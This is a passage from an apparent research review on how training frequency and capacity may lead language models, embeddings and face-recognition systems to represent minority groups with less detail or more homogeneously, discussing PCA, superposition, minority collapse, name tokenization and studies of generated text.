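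4. Compare majority groups with each other, such as White Americans from Ohio and White Americans from Oregon. These comparisons show how large a gap can arise from wording and chance when neither group is a racial minority. A gap between Hispanic and White Americans is informative only if it is clearly larger.

5. Collect answers to the same prompts from real members of both groups, and measure their variety in the same way. Suppose the human answers have a spread of 0.4 for Hispanic Americans and 0.5 for White Americans, and the model's have 0.2 and 0.25. The model has halved the variety of both groups, so it hasn't flattened one more than the other. Dividing by the human figure also cancels some of the encoder's bias, if that bias affects human and generated texts equally. Genuine human answers are hard to collect, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes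 a small pilot with paid online participants, in which the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

6. Train probes for individual attributes, such as profession, politics and home town, on equal numbers of people from each group, and compare each result with that group's floor. The descriptions should combine these attributes in the same proportions for both groups, so that a probe can't guess one from another more easily in one group. If Hispanic Americans' hidden states lie closer together and the probes also recover less about them, the model probably does store less detail about them, at least in a form that a simple probe can read.

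## Why training could leave rarer groups with less detail

There is a theoretical reason to expect models to store less detail about some groups. Training adjusts a language model to lower its average error over a very large body of text. If text about group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the total, and the model's average error on that text is $R_g$, training lowers

$$R=\sum_g \pi_g R_g$$

Other things being equal, representing a distinction reduces the total error more if the distinction comes up more often, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A model with limited capacity to store information therefore does best by using it for common distinctions.

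### What compression discards

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, is the simplest case. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, keeps a chosen number of them and discards the rest.

Suppose 90% of people differ only along a horizontal axis, with variance 1, and the other 10% differ only along a vertical axis, with variance $v$. Both groups average zero on both axes. The whole population's variance is then 0.9 horizontally and $0.1v$ vertically. If PCA can keep only one dimension, it keeps the vertical one only if $0.1v$ is greater than 0.9, so $v$ must exceed 9. Otherwise it maps every member of the minority to the same point. Even if $v$ is 4, which makes the minority's standard deviation twice the majority's, PCA erases all the differences between the minority's members unless it can keep both dimensions.

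Real groups usually differ on average too. Let $v$ be 1, and add a third axis on which the two groups' averages differ by 2. The variance along this axis is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2², or 0.36, compared with 0.1 along the minority's own axis. If PCA keeps two dimensions, it now keeps the majority's axis and the one that separates the groups. The compressed data are then enough to tell which group each person belongs to, but all members of the minority look identical.

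Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that PCA represents some groups less accurately than others in real data. They used it to compress 1,764-pixel photographs of faces to 20 dimensions or fewer, then rebuilt the photographs. The error was larger for women than for men, by up to 10% of the total error at 20 dimensions. In a set of credit records, the error was larger for less educated people.

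The gap between women and men remained when Samadi and colleagues sampled both equally often, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Women's faces may be harder to compress. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated each group's loss, which is its error minus the error it would have if PCA compressed that group alone. Women's average loss was also much higher than men's, so compressing the two groups together removed more detail from women's faces than from men's.

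Samadi and colleagues' alternative, Fair PCA, minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, which makes the losses equal. In the two-axis example with $v$ equal to 1, it would keep a diagonal direction, and each group would lose half of its variance. The average error would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so a method that minimises average error doesn't choose this direction. With extra dimensions, treating the groups fairly adds much less to the average error. For any given number of dimensions, their algorithm needs at most one more to match the best fair result.

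### Storing more features than dimensions

Unlike PCA, a neural network can keep more independent features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is any property an input may have, such as mentioning a particular person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list.

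Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. For example, a network could use positive numbers for "is a nurse" and negative numbers for "lives in Ohio". Sharing fails only when both are true, which seldom happens if each is rare. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features if all five were present in every input. It kept four if each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five if each was absent 90% of the time.

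The network learned by minimising

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the true value of feature $i$, $x'_i$ is the rebuilt value and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. Frequency matters because the sum covers every input $x$. Leaving out a feature that is usually absent adds little to the total, just as leaving out an unimportant one does.

A network can therefore store more features when all of them become rarer together, because they interfere with each other less often. But when only one becomes rarer, storing it becomes less worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs. The network arranged them in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the others moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was to drop it. A language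 model could likewise drop a feature that distinguishes, say, Honduran from Guatemalan Americans if that feature shared space with much more common ones.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a loss of detail within a group. They created pairs of features that were always present together but varied independently in strength. When the network had too little room for both, it stored their sum and discarded the difference between them. If text about a group always mentioned family and religion together, a model might record how much the two matter to a person overall but not which matters more. However, the pairs merged when they were common, and none did when each was present in 5% of inputs or fewer, so this effect wouldn't affect rare groups more than common ones.

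Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these findings apply to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing a model's true features, which researchers know only in toy models. Researchers therefore can't yet list the features a language model has dropped for each group.

### When rare classes merge

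Imbalanced training can also make rare groups hard to tell apart. An image classifier usually stores one list of numbers for each class and picks the class whose list best matches the image's hidden state. If every class has the same number of training images, training ideally spreads the lists as far apart as possible, so that with ten classes, any two lists have a cosine similarity of −1/9.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network trained on many more images of some classes than of others. As the imbalance grows, the lists of weights the network uses to score the rare classes become more similar, and above a certain ratio they become identical. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image shows. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse and also observed it in real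 networks trained on photographs and on images of clothing.

In one experiment, each rare class had only five or six training images, while the number of images in each common class increased. By the time each common class had 1,000 times as many images as each rare class, accuracy on the rare classes had fallen, although their images had not changed. The outcome therefore depends partly on how rare a class is relative to the others, as in the pentagon experiment.

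Minority collapse merges rare classes with each other rather than removing detail within one class, much like BERT's confusion of Haiti with other countries. Fang and colleagues' theory also predicts that the images within each class, whether common or rare, all converge on a single hidden state. That prediction probably doesn't apply to language models. A classifier that only has to label an image "dog" gains nothing from distinguishing one dog from another, but a language model has to predict what comes next in a text about a person, which often depends on how that person differs from others in the group.

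*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) discusses a related reason why language models can represent rare tokens similarly. Each training step raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the probability of the others. Since a rare token is almost never the correct one, training mostly pushes rare tokens away from the model's hidden states, and they end up clustered together regardless of their meaning.

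The paper also tested whether small models could identify the grammatical sentence in a pair. Their accuracy was up to 13.7 percentage points higher when the grammatical sentence contained the more frequent words. These models were trained on only about 10 million words, so the effect may be weaker in large models. Rare first names could cluster in the same way, which would make them harder to distinguish. But a model could still represent two people in detail once the text had described them.

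### Detail that a model stores but doesn't use

A model can perform badly on a minority even when its hidden states contain the necessary detail. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, developed a method called MARLA for correcting such failures without knowing who belongs to which group. It takes a trained classifier and gives each example a weight proportional to

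$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method emphasises mistakes. MARLA then finds the directions in which the weighted hidden states vary most, and corrects the classifier only along those directions.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA's correction with one along ordinary PCA directions, which ignore the weights. In their simplest artificial dataset, 1,000 majority examples depend on one direction and 150 minority examples on another. The original classifier got about half of the minority examples right, no better than guessing. MARLA's correction raised minority accuracy to about 80% with a single direction, while the PCA correction didn't help.

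The cause is the same arithmetic as in the two-axis example. The minority's direction has a variance of 1 among its own members, but only about 0.13 across the whole dataset. The researchers also added 15 directions of random noise that affect only the majority, each with an overall variance of about 0.22. PCA therefore ranks all 15 noise directions above the minority's. This shows that PCA can fail this way, but the researchers designed the data to make it fail.

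Results on real data were similar but less extreme. In one task, a classifier used hidden states from BERT to identify toxic online comments, many of which mention a demographic group. On the group where the classifier did worst, its accuracy was 71.6% with MARLA's directions and 54.2% with the same number of PCA directions. In two sets of hospital records, MARLA's advantage was only 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

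For the toxic comments, the PCA directions matched the average differences between demographic groups better than MARLA's directions did, scoring 0.68 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they were much worse at matching the directions needed to correct the classifier's errors, scoring 0.22 against MARLA's 0.75. This resembles the three-axis example, in which the compressed data preserve group membership but lose the differences that matter within the minority.

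Yet these results count against the claim that the model failed to store the detail. MARLA changes only the classifier's final step, and Gourabathina and colleagues note that it can't recover information missing from the hidden states. So where MARLA helped, the hidden states already contained the information. Researchers who examine only the directions of greatest spread could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks detail about a minority.

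### Training on text with controlled frequencies

The easiest way to test the capacity argument is to train language models on text in which researchers control how often each fact appears. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed biographies of these people with ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture, and checked whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

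A model with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) memorized almost none of the biographies of 320,000 people when those biographies made up 25% or less of its training text. Its accuracy improved steadily only once their share exceeded 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share.

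More training barely helped when the share of biographies in the text was below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept that share at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times longer, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost none of the facts. Larger models needed a smaller share. As model size increased with the mix held constant, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size, then rose quickly above 60%.

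Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes its total error by storing whatever reduces error most per unit of space, and below the threshold that is always web text. How often each separate fact appears is what matters, so their thresholds don't mean that a group needs 30% of all text. At that share, each of the 320,000 people accounts for only about one millionth of the text.

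This is strong evidence that relative frequency can determine what a model stores. But the experiment compared biographies with web text, not one group of people with another. The invented facts were also random, so the models had to memorise each one separately. Much of what distinguishes real people is easier to learn because it follows general patterns. A model that has learned how nurses' lives differ from farmers' lives can apply this to a group that seldom appears in its training data.

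A shortage of capacity could cause a language model to lose facts about individual members of a minority without making its stories about them more alike. The model's training error for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the model hasn't stored where someone was born, it minimises its expected error by giving each city its true share of births. Biographies sampled from those probabilities will include as wide a range of birth cities as the real ones. The range will narrow only if something else restricts the choice, for example if the model always picks the most likely city. PCA, by contrast, replaces lost detail with the average.

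### Where the capacity argument is weak

The largest models have far more capacity than those in these experiments, and in the two-axis example one extra dimension is enough to preserve everything. Even with spare capacity, some facts will always be too rare to be worth storing. Fang and colleagues also point out that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, limits what even a big network can represent. But text about Black Americans or women is plentiful and constantly distinguishes people within those groups by profession or personality, so the argument is more convincing for small groups that writers seldom mention.

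The capacity argument depends on a group's share of the text, which may differ greatly from its share of the population, as the counts of first names showed. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a group will lose detail just because it has low status.

Frequent mentions may not help if they all describe a group in the same way. In the two-axis example, $v$ is the variety in the text, which may be less than the variety among real people. If writers describe a marked group so narrowly that $v$ is 0.25, PCA with one dimension keeps the group's axis only if the group makes up more than 80% of the text. Even a model with unlimited capacity would learn the narrow description, because that is what the text contains. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that models' descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas contained more words typical of the group and were less varied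 than those of other racial and ethnic groups. One possible cause is that the training text describes these groups narrowly.

The two-axis example also assumes that the minority's members differ in ways the majority's don't. Most differences between people, such as age, profession and temperament, exist in every group. If both groups vary along the same axis, PCA keeps that axis for both, however small the minority is. The capacity argument therefore predicts that a model will lose distinctions that matter mainly within a minority, such as national origin among Hispanic Americans or caste among Indian Americans. It gives little reason to expect a model to lose distinctions found in every group, such as the difference between a Hispanic nurse and a Hispanic farmer.

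Researchers could test these explanations by extending the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which trained models on invented biographies where some people, the "celebrities", appeared more often than everyone else. They could put all the celebrities in one named group and everyone else in another, keep both groups equally varied, and change each group's share of the text and the size of the model separately. If limited capacity is the cause, the rarer group should lose detail as its share falls, and a larger model should recover it. Researchers could then keep the shares equal and make one group's biographies repetitive. A larger model shouldn't help there, because the text about that group would lack variety.

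## What embeddings of names, countries and faces show

Experiments with invented people can isolate a cause, but they don't show how models trained on ordinary data represent real groups. Researchers have studied this through the embeddings and hidden states of first names, country names and faces. They found that models represent rare names differently from common ones. But most of these studies compare a model's representations of the same name in different sentences, or examine how the model splits the name into tokens. Only a few, mainly on faces, measure how far apart a model places different members of a group.

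### One name in many sentences

In the best-known study of names, a 2021 experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan put 3,757 first names into the same 1,000 sentences. They tested four small models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet.

The rank correlation between a name's frequency and its self-similarity ranged from −0.523 to −0.763, depending on the model and layer. A value of −1 would mean that a rarer name was always more self-similar than a more common one.

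The way models split names into tokens could explain part of this. The second piece of a split name always follows the same first piece, so part of its context never changes, and that alone may make the name look more self-similar. In every layer that Wolfe and Caliskan report, names split into several tokens were more self-similar than single-token names, and the gap was widest in GPT-2's last layer (0.974 against 0.810). The effects of splitting and rarity are hard to separate, because in BERT a name's frequency correlated at 0.835 with whether it was a single token.

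Wolfe and Caliskan based their argument for overfitting on how similar each name's representation in later layers was to its starting embedding. Rare names seemed to change more than common ones, with correlations of up to 0.702 between frequency and this similarity. If a model had simply learned too little about a rare name, it should barely have changed that name's embedding.

The bug that Wolfe reported in the 2022 erratum swapped the rows and columns of the data before this calculation. After the correction, the correlations were no longer statistically significant, but the finding about self-similarity still stands.

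The study also gives mixed evidence on whether models stereotype people because they know too little about them. Among the names of Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans, BERT associated rarer names less with pleasant words, with a correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness. But the correlation was −0.021 when Wolfe and Caliskan used a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. BERT also associated common women's names more strongly with family, as opposed to career, than rare women's names. Frequent mentions therefore don't protect a name from stereotypes and may reinforce them.

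Wolfe and Caliskan compare their result to the brain-imaging study by Hughes and colleagues, in which people responded less to differences between faces of another race. The comparison is loose because Hughes and colleagues showed people different faces, while self-similarity compares a name only with itself. The equivalent test for a language model would compare different names.

### Different names in the same model

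In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) gave GPT-2 extra training on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, such as what someone will do after a doctor tells them to rest. They then took names from the 200 most common and the 200 rarest in US birth records, and measured how similar the model's embeddings of the names in each set were to one another. In GPT-2's last layer, the embeddings of rare names were less alike than those of common names.

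This result and Wolfe and Caliskan's can both be true, although they look like opposites. Suppose a model represents each name by two numbers, and four names appear in the same two sentences.

| | In the first sentence | In the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare name 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Rare name 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Common name 1 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Common name 2 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

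Each rare name has the same embedding in both sentences, so its self-similarity is 1, compared with 0.96 for each common name. But within either sentence, the cosine similarity between the two rare names is 0, while between the two common names it is 1, because the embeddings of both common names adapt to the sentence.

Jeoung and colleagues' rare names lie far apart, but this may not be evidence against the claim that models store less about rarely mentioned people, because distance does not always mean detail. The rare names include "Leuven", "Navajo" and "Windfield", which GPT-2 splits into several pieces, so they may lie far apart only because they are spelled differently. The two sets of names also differ in frequency rather than race, so comparing them reveals little about racial minorities.

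The models' answers show a similar pattern. After the extra training, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa answered questions with rare names about as accurately as questions with common ones. But their answers to the same question agreed about 1% to 2% less across rare names than across common names. If the models treated rare names as interchangeable, swapping them should have changed the answers less often than swapping common names did.

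Neither study tests whether a model places Black Americans closer to one another than it places White Americans to one another, although Wolfe and Caliskan's sentences could be used for this.

### Country names

Zhou and colleagues compared different country names with one another, using the 134 that are single tokens in BERT. The rarest tenth were more similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.610, than the most common tenth, which averaged 0.582.

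The difference is statistically significant but small. Frequency explained 8% of the variance in each country's average similarity to the others, and 9% when every country appeared in identical sentences. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because cosine similarity in BERT tends to understate how similar frequent words are.

Zhou and colleagues found that countries with multi-token names were more alike than countries with single-token names with the tokens averaged (0.668 against 0.628), but less alike with only the first token used (0.589 against 0.625). Both differences are larger than the gap between rare and common countries, so a study that mixes single-token and multi-token names could find either result, depending on its method.

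Zhou and colleagues found a clearer difference when they tested what BERT predicts. They took 100 Wikipedia sentences about each country, hid the country's name and had BERT fill it in. BERT was right 42% of the time for the richest quarter of countries and 26% for the poorest quarter. Richer countries also tend to appear more often in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). The ten countries BERT named most often made up 25% of its predictions, and the ten it named least often made up 2%. For a sentence about the poorest country in the world, its predictions were China, India and Brazil.

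Training on more general text did not close the gap. RoBERTa, which was trained on over 160 gigabytes more text than BERT, scored 39% for the richest quarter and 14% for the poorest. A version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 more languages scored 29% and 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra text repeats the same imbalance, since much of it is in German, French and Polish.

The researchers then trained BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries, going through the sentences four times. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6% for those countries and fell from 31.6% to 28.9% for the others.

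Despite the gain, average accuracy across all 134 countries slipped from 31.6% to 31.2%, because the second group had far more countries. The chosen countries' share of BERT's guesses also rose from 18% to 44%, although they were the right answer in only about 15% of the sentences. BERT may simply have learned to name these countries more often. Finding out whether it also learned to distinguish them better from other countries would require measuring their embeddings again after the training.

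### Which names get their own token

More recent models still split some groups' names more often than others'. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The tokenizers belong to models such as GPT-5, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, and some are identical, so there are only eight distinct patterns. Fewer than 5% of the names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 are single tokens in all 12.

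To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei selected 7,469 fairly common names for which at least 70% of bearers belong to one racial or ethnic group and at least 70% are of one gender. The table shows how many of these names are a single token in at least one tokenizer. The last column gives the odds of a name being a single token relative to White-associated names, adjusted for gender, the name's length and how many people have it.

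| Group associated with the name | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Adjusted odds relative to White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47% | 1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 46% | 1.55 |
| Hispanic | 24% | 0.47 |
| Black | 18% | 0.42 |

If a White-associated name has a 50% chance of being a single token, a Black-associated name of the same gender, length and number of bearers has a chance of about 30%. The chance is about 32% for such a Hispanic-associated name and 61% for such an Asian-associated one.

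This adjustment uses the number of people with a name, which may differ greatly from how often the name appears in the training text. If writers mention Black and Hispanic people less often relative to their numbers, that could explain much of the remaining gap. A name split into several tokens can also have a detailed representation, because a model can build up detail about it in its later layers.

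### What changes when a model splits a name

Nayeem and Rafiei therefore tested whether splitting affects what happens inside a model. They formed 200 pairs of names that were associated with the same race and gender, similar in length and about equally common. One name in each pair was a single token in all three of the small open models they used (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B), and the other was two or three tokens in each. "Emily" and "Emilee" illustrate this difference.

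Each prompt described a person and ended with a phrase such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". The descriptions covered fellowship applicants, job applicants, patients and people seeking a loan. Nayeem and Rafiei took the hidden state from a middle layer and converted it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. They then calculated a score,

$$S=\sum_a P(a)\,w_a$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of adjective $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight. For fellowships, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For patients, a higher score means greater medical concern, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.

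They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half to test for a difference. The table gives the average score of the single-token names minus that of the split names. The last column gives the same difference calculated from the model's final probabilities, which determine the word it writes.

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average, middle layer | Average, final output |
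|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

In the middle layers, the average gap favours single-token names on every task, but nearly all of it comes from Qwen. By the final output, the gap has reversed for hiring and medical concern, and for fellowships it is too small to distinguish from zero. Results were also mixed in a wider test of eight models, with positive gaps in 23 of 32 combinations of model and task.

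The gap carries over to new names. When Nayeem and Rafiei estimated it from the first half of the pairs and subtracted that estimate from the second half, the fellowship gap shrank from 0.131 to 0.004 and the lending gap from 0.051 to 0.014. The gap was positive within every racial group and largest for Black-associated names, at 0.179 for fellowships compared with 0.111 for White-associated names, but each figure is based on 25 pairs and the margins of error overlap.

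The higher scores for single-token names in Qwen and Llama look more like a general shift in favor of those names than a sign that the models represent the applicants in more detail. Nayeem and Rafiei varied how strong each applicant's record was, and the single-token names scored higher whether the record was strong or weak. If the models represented these applicants in more detail, the weak ones should score lower than weak applicants with other names.

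In a last experiment, the researchers used activation steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. They asked the model to choose between two candidates with identical records for one place. They pushed one name's hidden states towards favourable adjectives and the other's away from them, then did the reverse and compared the model's choices. The choice moved towards the favoured name for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. The shifts were 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral, on a measure based on the probabilities of the two answers. In Qwen and Llama, pushing along random or unrelated directions had less effect. In Ministral, this difference was clear only at a slightly earlier layer.

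This direction evidently affects which candidate the models choose. But the experiment doesn't show that splitting a name causes worse treatment, because Nayeem and Rafiei changed the hidden states directly and could have done the same with any name. It also doesn't test whether the model distinguishes among Black Americans less finely than among White Americans. The study's main practical lesson is that researchers who use names to compare groups may partly be comparing single-token names with split ones.

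### Faces

Face-recognition models offer more direct evidence because they are trained to tell people apart. They turn each photograph into an embedding, and training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people further apart. These models don't process language, but they can show how the mix of people in training data affects how spread out the embeddings are within each group.

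Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, studied VGG-Face, an older model. About 87% of the people in its training photographs were White, 10% were Black and 2% were Asian. When tested on 100 other people from each group, the model represented White people's faces as the least similar to one another and Black people's faces as the most similar. It also identified White people more accurately than Asian people. It was more accurate for White people than for Black people too, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

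The model identified people less accurately when their faces were more similar to others of their race (correlation −0.458), as the storage claim predicts. But how spread out each group's faces were didn't match the group's frequency in the training data. Asian faces were more spread out than Black faces, even though the data included four times as many Black people. The groups' photographs may also have differed in lighting or variety.

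Tian and colleagues retrained the network on photographs of 304 people to test the effect of the training data. A network trained only on White people identified White faces more accurately than Asian ones, and a network trained only on Asian people identified Asian faces more accurately. When the training set had 152 people from each group, the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the mix of faces affects accuracy. But they measured spread in the original network, so the experiment doesn't establish that the mix affects accuracy by changing the spread.

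More recent models also place people from some groups closer together. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) assembled a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups and both genders. For each face they tested, they found the 128 most similar people in this set and measured how tightly they were packed. Faces of people who are not White tended to lie in denser regions. Photographs of the same person were about equally spread out in every group, so the groups differ in how far apart the model places different people.

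The difference is small, though. Modern face embeddings of two different people are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near 0, so ordinary measures of density were nearly the same for everyone. Bultygov and colleagues had to subtract a fixed angle from every comparison before group differences became visible.

Models also weren't always less accurate for groups whose faces were packed more densely. Bultygov and colleagues list results for 13 models that judge whether two photographs show the same person. All four models trained on large, unbalanced datasets were most accurate for Asian faces. The best of them was right for 99.4% of Asian pairs, 98.9% of White pairs and 98.6% of African pairs. A group's faces can lie close together and still be easy to tell apart, as long as photographs of the same person lie even closer. Density matters more when a system applies one similarity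 threshold to everyone, because the system will then mistake different people for the same person more often in the denser group.

The same list suggests that balanced data may not be enough to remove the gaps. Nine of the models were trained on a dataset with equal numbers of people from four racial groups, and most of them still recognised White faces best. Their accuracy generally varied more between groups than that of the four models trained on large, unbalanced datasets. Tian and colleagues' balanced network had no significant gap, but they trained it on only 304 people and compared only two groups.

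A third study is easy to misread as evidence about within-group detail. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, examined FairFace, a model that estimates a person's race, gender and age from a photograph. For each pair of racial groups, they calculated

$$S_{ij}=\frac{d(\mu_i,\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}}$$

Here $d(\mu_i,\mu_j)$ is the distance between the two groups' centres, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the typical distances of faces from their own group's centre. White, Black and Asian faces were well separated, with values between 5.96 and 7.02. Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces overlapped heavily, with values between 0.11 and 0.48.

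This is a loss of detail between groups, like BERT's confusion of Haiti with other countries. The ratio can't show which group has the least internal variety, because a low value can come from centres that are close together or from groups that are widely spread. The embeddings also come from the part of FairFace that classifies race. Training does little to make that part preserve differences between people of the same race, so a high value may partly mean that it has discarded them. The overlap may not be a fault of the model. Wei and colleagues showed computer-generated faces to 19 people, who labelled at least 89% of the Asian, Black and White faces as intended but often confused the other three groups.

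### Why Asian names and faces don't fit a simple pattern

In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, Asian-associated names are single tokens about as often as White-associated names, and more often after the adjustments. If a group's size determined how models represent it, Asian-associated names would be the most likely to be split into several tokens, because there are fewer Asian Americans than Black or Hispanic Americans.

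One possible reason is that tokenizers learn from text in many languages, so a name that is rare in Florida may be common in text from Asia. Nayeem and Rafiei also counted a name as a single token if any of eight versions of it, with different capitalisation and spacing, was a single token, so a name that is also an ordinary word could qualify.

The results also depend on which names a study uses. Wolfe and Caliskan found that 56% of Black men's names and 33% of Asian men's names were single tokens in BERT. In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, the order is reversed, at 25% and 57%. The two studies used different tokenizers, but also different lists of names. Wolfe and Caliskan assigned each name to the most common race among its bearers, even if less than half of them were of that race. Nayeem and Rafiei's 70% rule favours distinctively Black names, which writers may mention less often than names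 that Black and White Americans share.

The adjusted odds that a name is a single token are 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, even though women are about half the population. This is further evidence that group size is not what matters. Nayeem and Rafiei's data don't include how often anyone writes about the people with each name, so they can't show whether the gap exists because women are mentioned less or because they have lower status.

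## What generated text and images show

A name's embedding reveals little about what a model writes about the person, so researchers have also compared the text and images that models produce for different groups. Models often portray minority groups as more uniform than majority groups, but the result depends heavily on how the prompt signals the group and how researchers measure variety.

### ChatGPT's short texts about eight groups

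In July 2023, Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research, using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, from biographies and social media profiles to horror stories, and collected 500 texts for each of the 104 prompts.

One study encoded generated texts with BERT and compared each text with the others from the same prompt. On average, texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men.

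Most of the gender gap came from texts about Hispanic Americans, where those about women were 0.12 standard deviations more alike than those about men. The difference was about 0.01 for African and Asian Americans and zero for White Americans. With two of the six alternative encoders, texts about Asian and White American men were more alike than texts about women in the same groups. If women's lower status led ChatGPT to portray them as uniform, the gap should appear in every racial group, so these results give little support to that explanation.

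Some of the similarity arises because the texts answer the same prompt, but that can't easily explain a gap between groups, since the prompts for all eight groups asked for the same formats and length. A bigger limitation is that the analysis assumed the gap between groups was the same in all 13 formats, so a moderate gap in every format could produce the same average as a huge gap in a few.

### Whether shared topics explain the gap

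Texts about a group may be alike only because they share a topic. To check this, Lee and colleagues used a program that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. The two most common of its 15 topics concerned hardship, with typical words such as "adversity" and "barrier". The table gives similarity gaps relative to White Americans, in standard deviations. The last column shows how many of a group's texts fell into that group's five most common topics.

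| Group | Similarity gap with BERT | Range across seven encoder settings | Texts mainly about hardship | Texts in the top five topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.49 | 42% | 68% |
| Asian Americans | 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 26% | 57% |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.44 | 19% | 54% |
| White Americans | 0 | 0 | 4% | 70% |

ChatGPT wrote about hardship almost 12 times as often for African Americans as for White Americans. Some of that difference could reflect real discrimination. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models that write about images. When shown pictures of Black people, the models referred to "overcoming obstacles". The paper notes that it is hard to define an unbiased story, since it may be reasonable to mention the discrimination a Black person faces.

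But hardship explains only part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues told ChatGPT not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the share of texts about minorities that contained "adversity" or "barrier" fell from 24.8% to 3.0%. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were still more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30 standard deviations. Texts about minorities were also more alike when every story was about a chef cooking for a loved one.

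The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the bias. ChatGPT's texts about White Americans were more concentrated in a few topics than its texts about Asian or Hispanic Americans, and about as concentrated as its texts about African Americans. Texts about minorities may share phrasing more than subject matter, or the encoders may make them look more alike than they are.

### A test without an encoder

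In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, Lee and Lai (2024) avoided encoders by asking for single words or short phrases. For example, they might tell GPT-4 that an American named Tanisha is playing a sport and ask it to name the sport. They used 15 first names for each of the eight groups and collected 50 answers per name in each of 18 situations, such as eating, shopping and dreaming. They then calculated the probability of differentiation, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ.

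| Situation | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a sport | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Reading a book | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Preparing food | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Commuting | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

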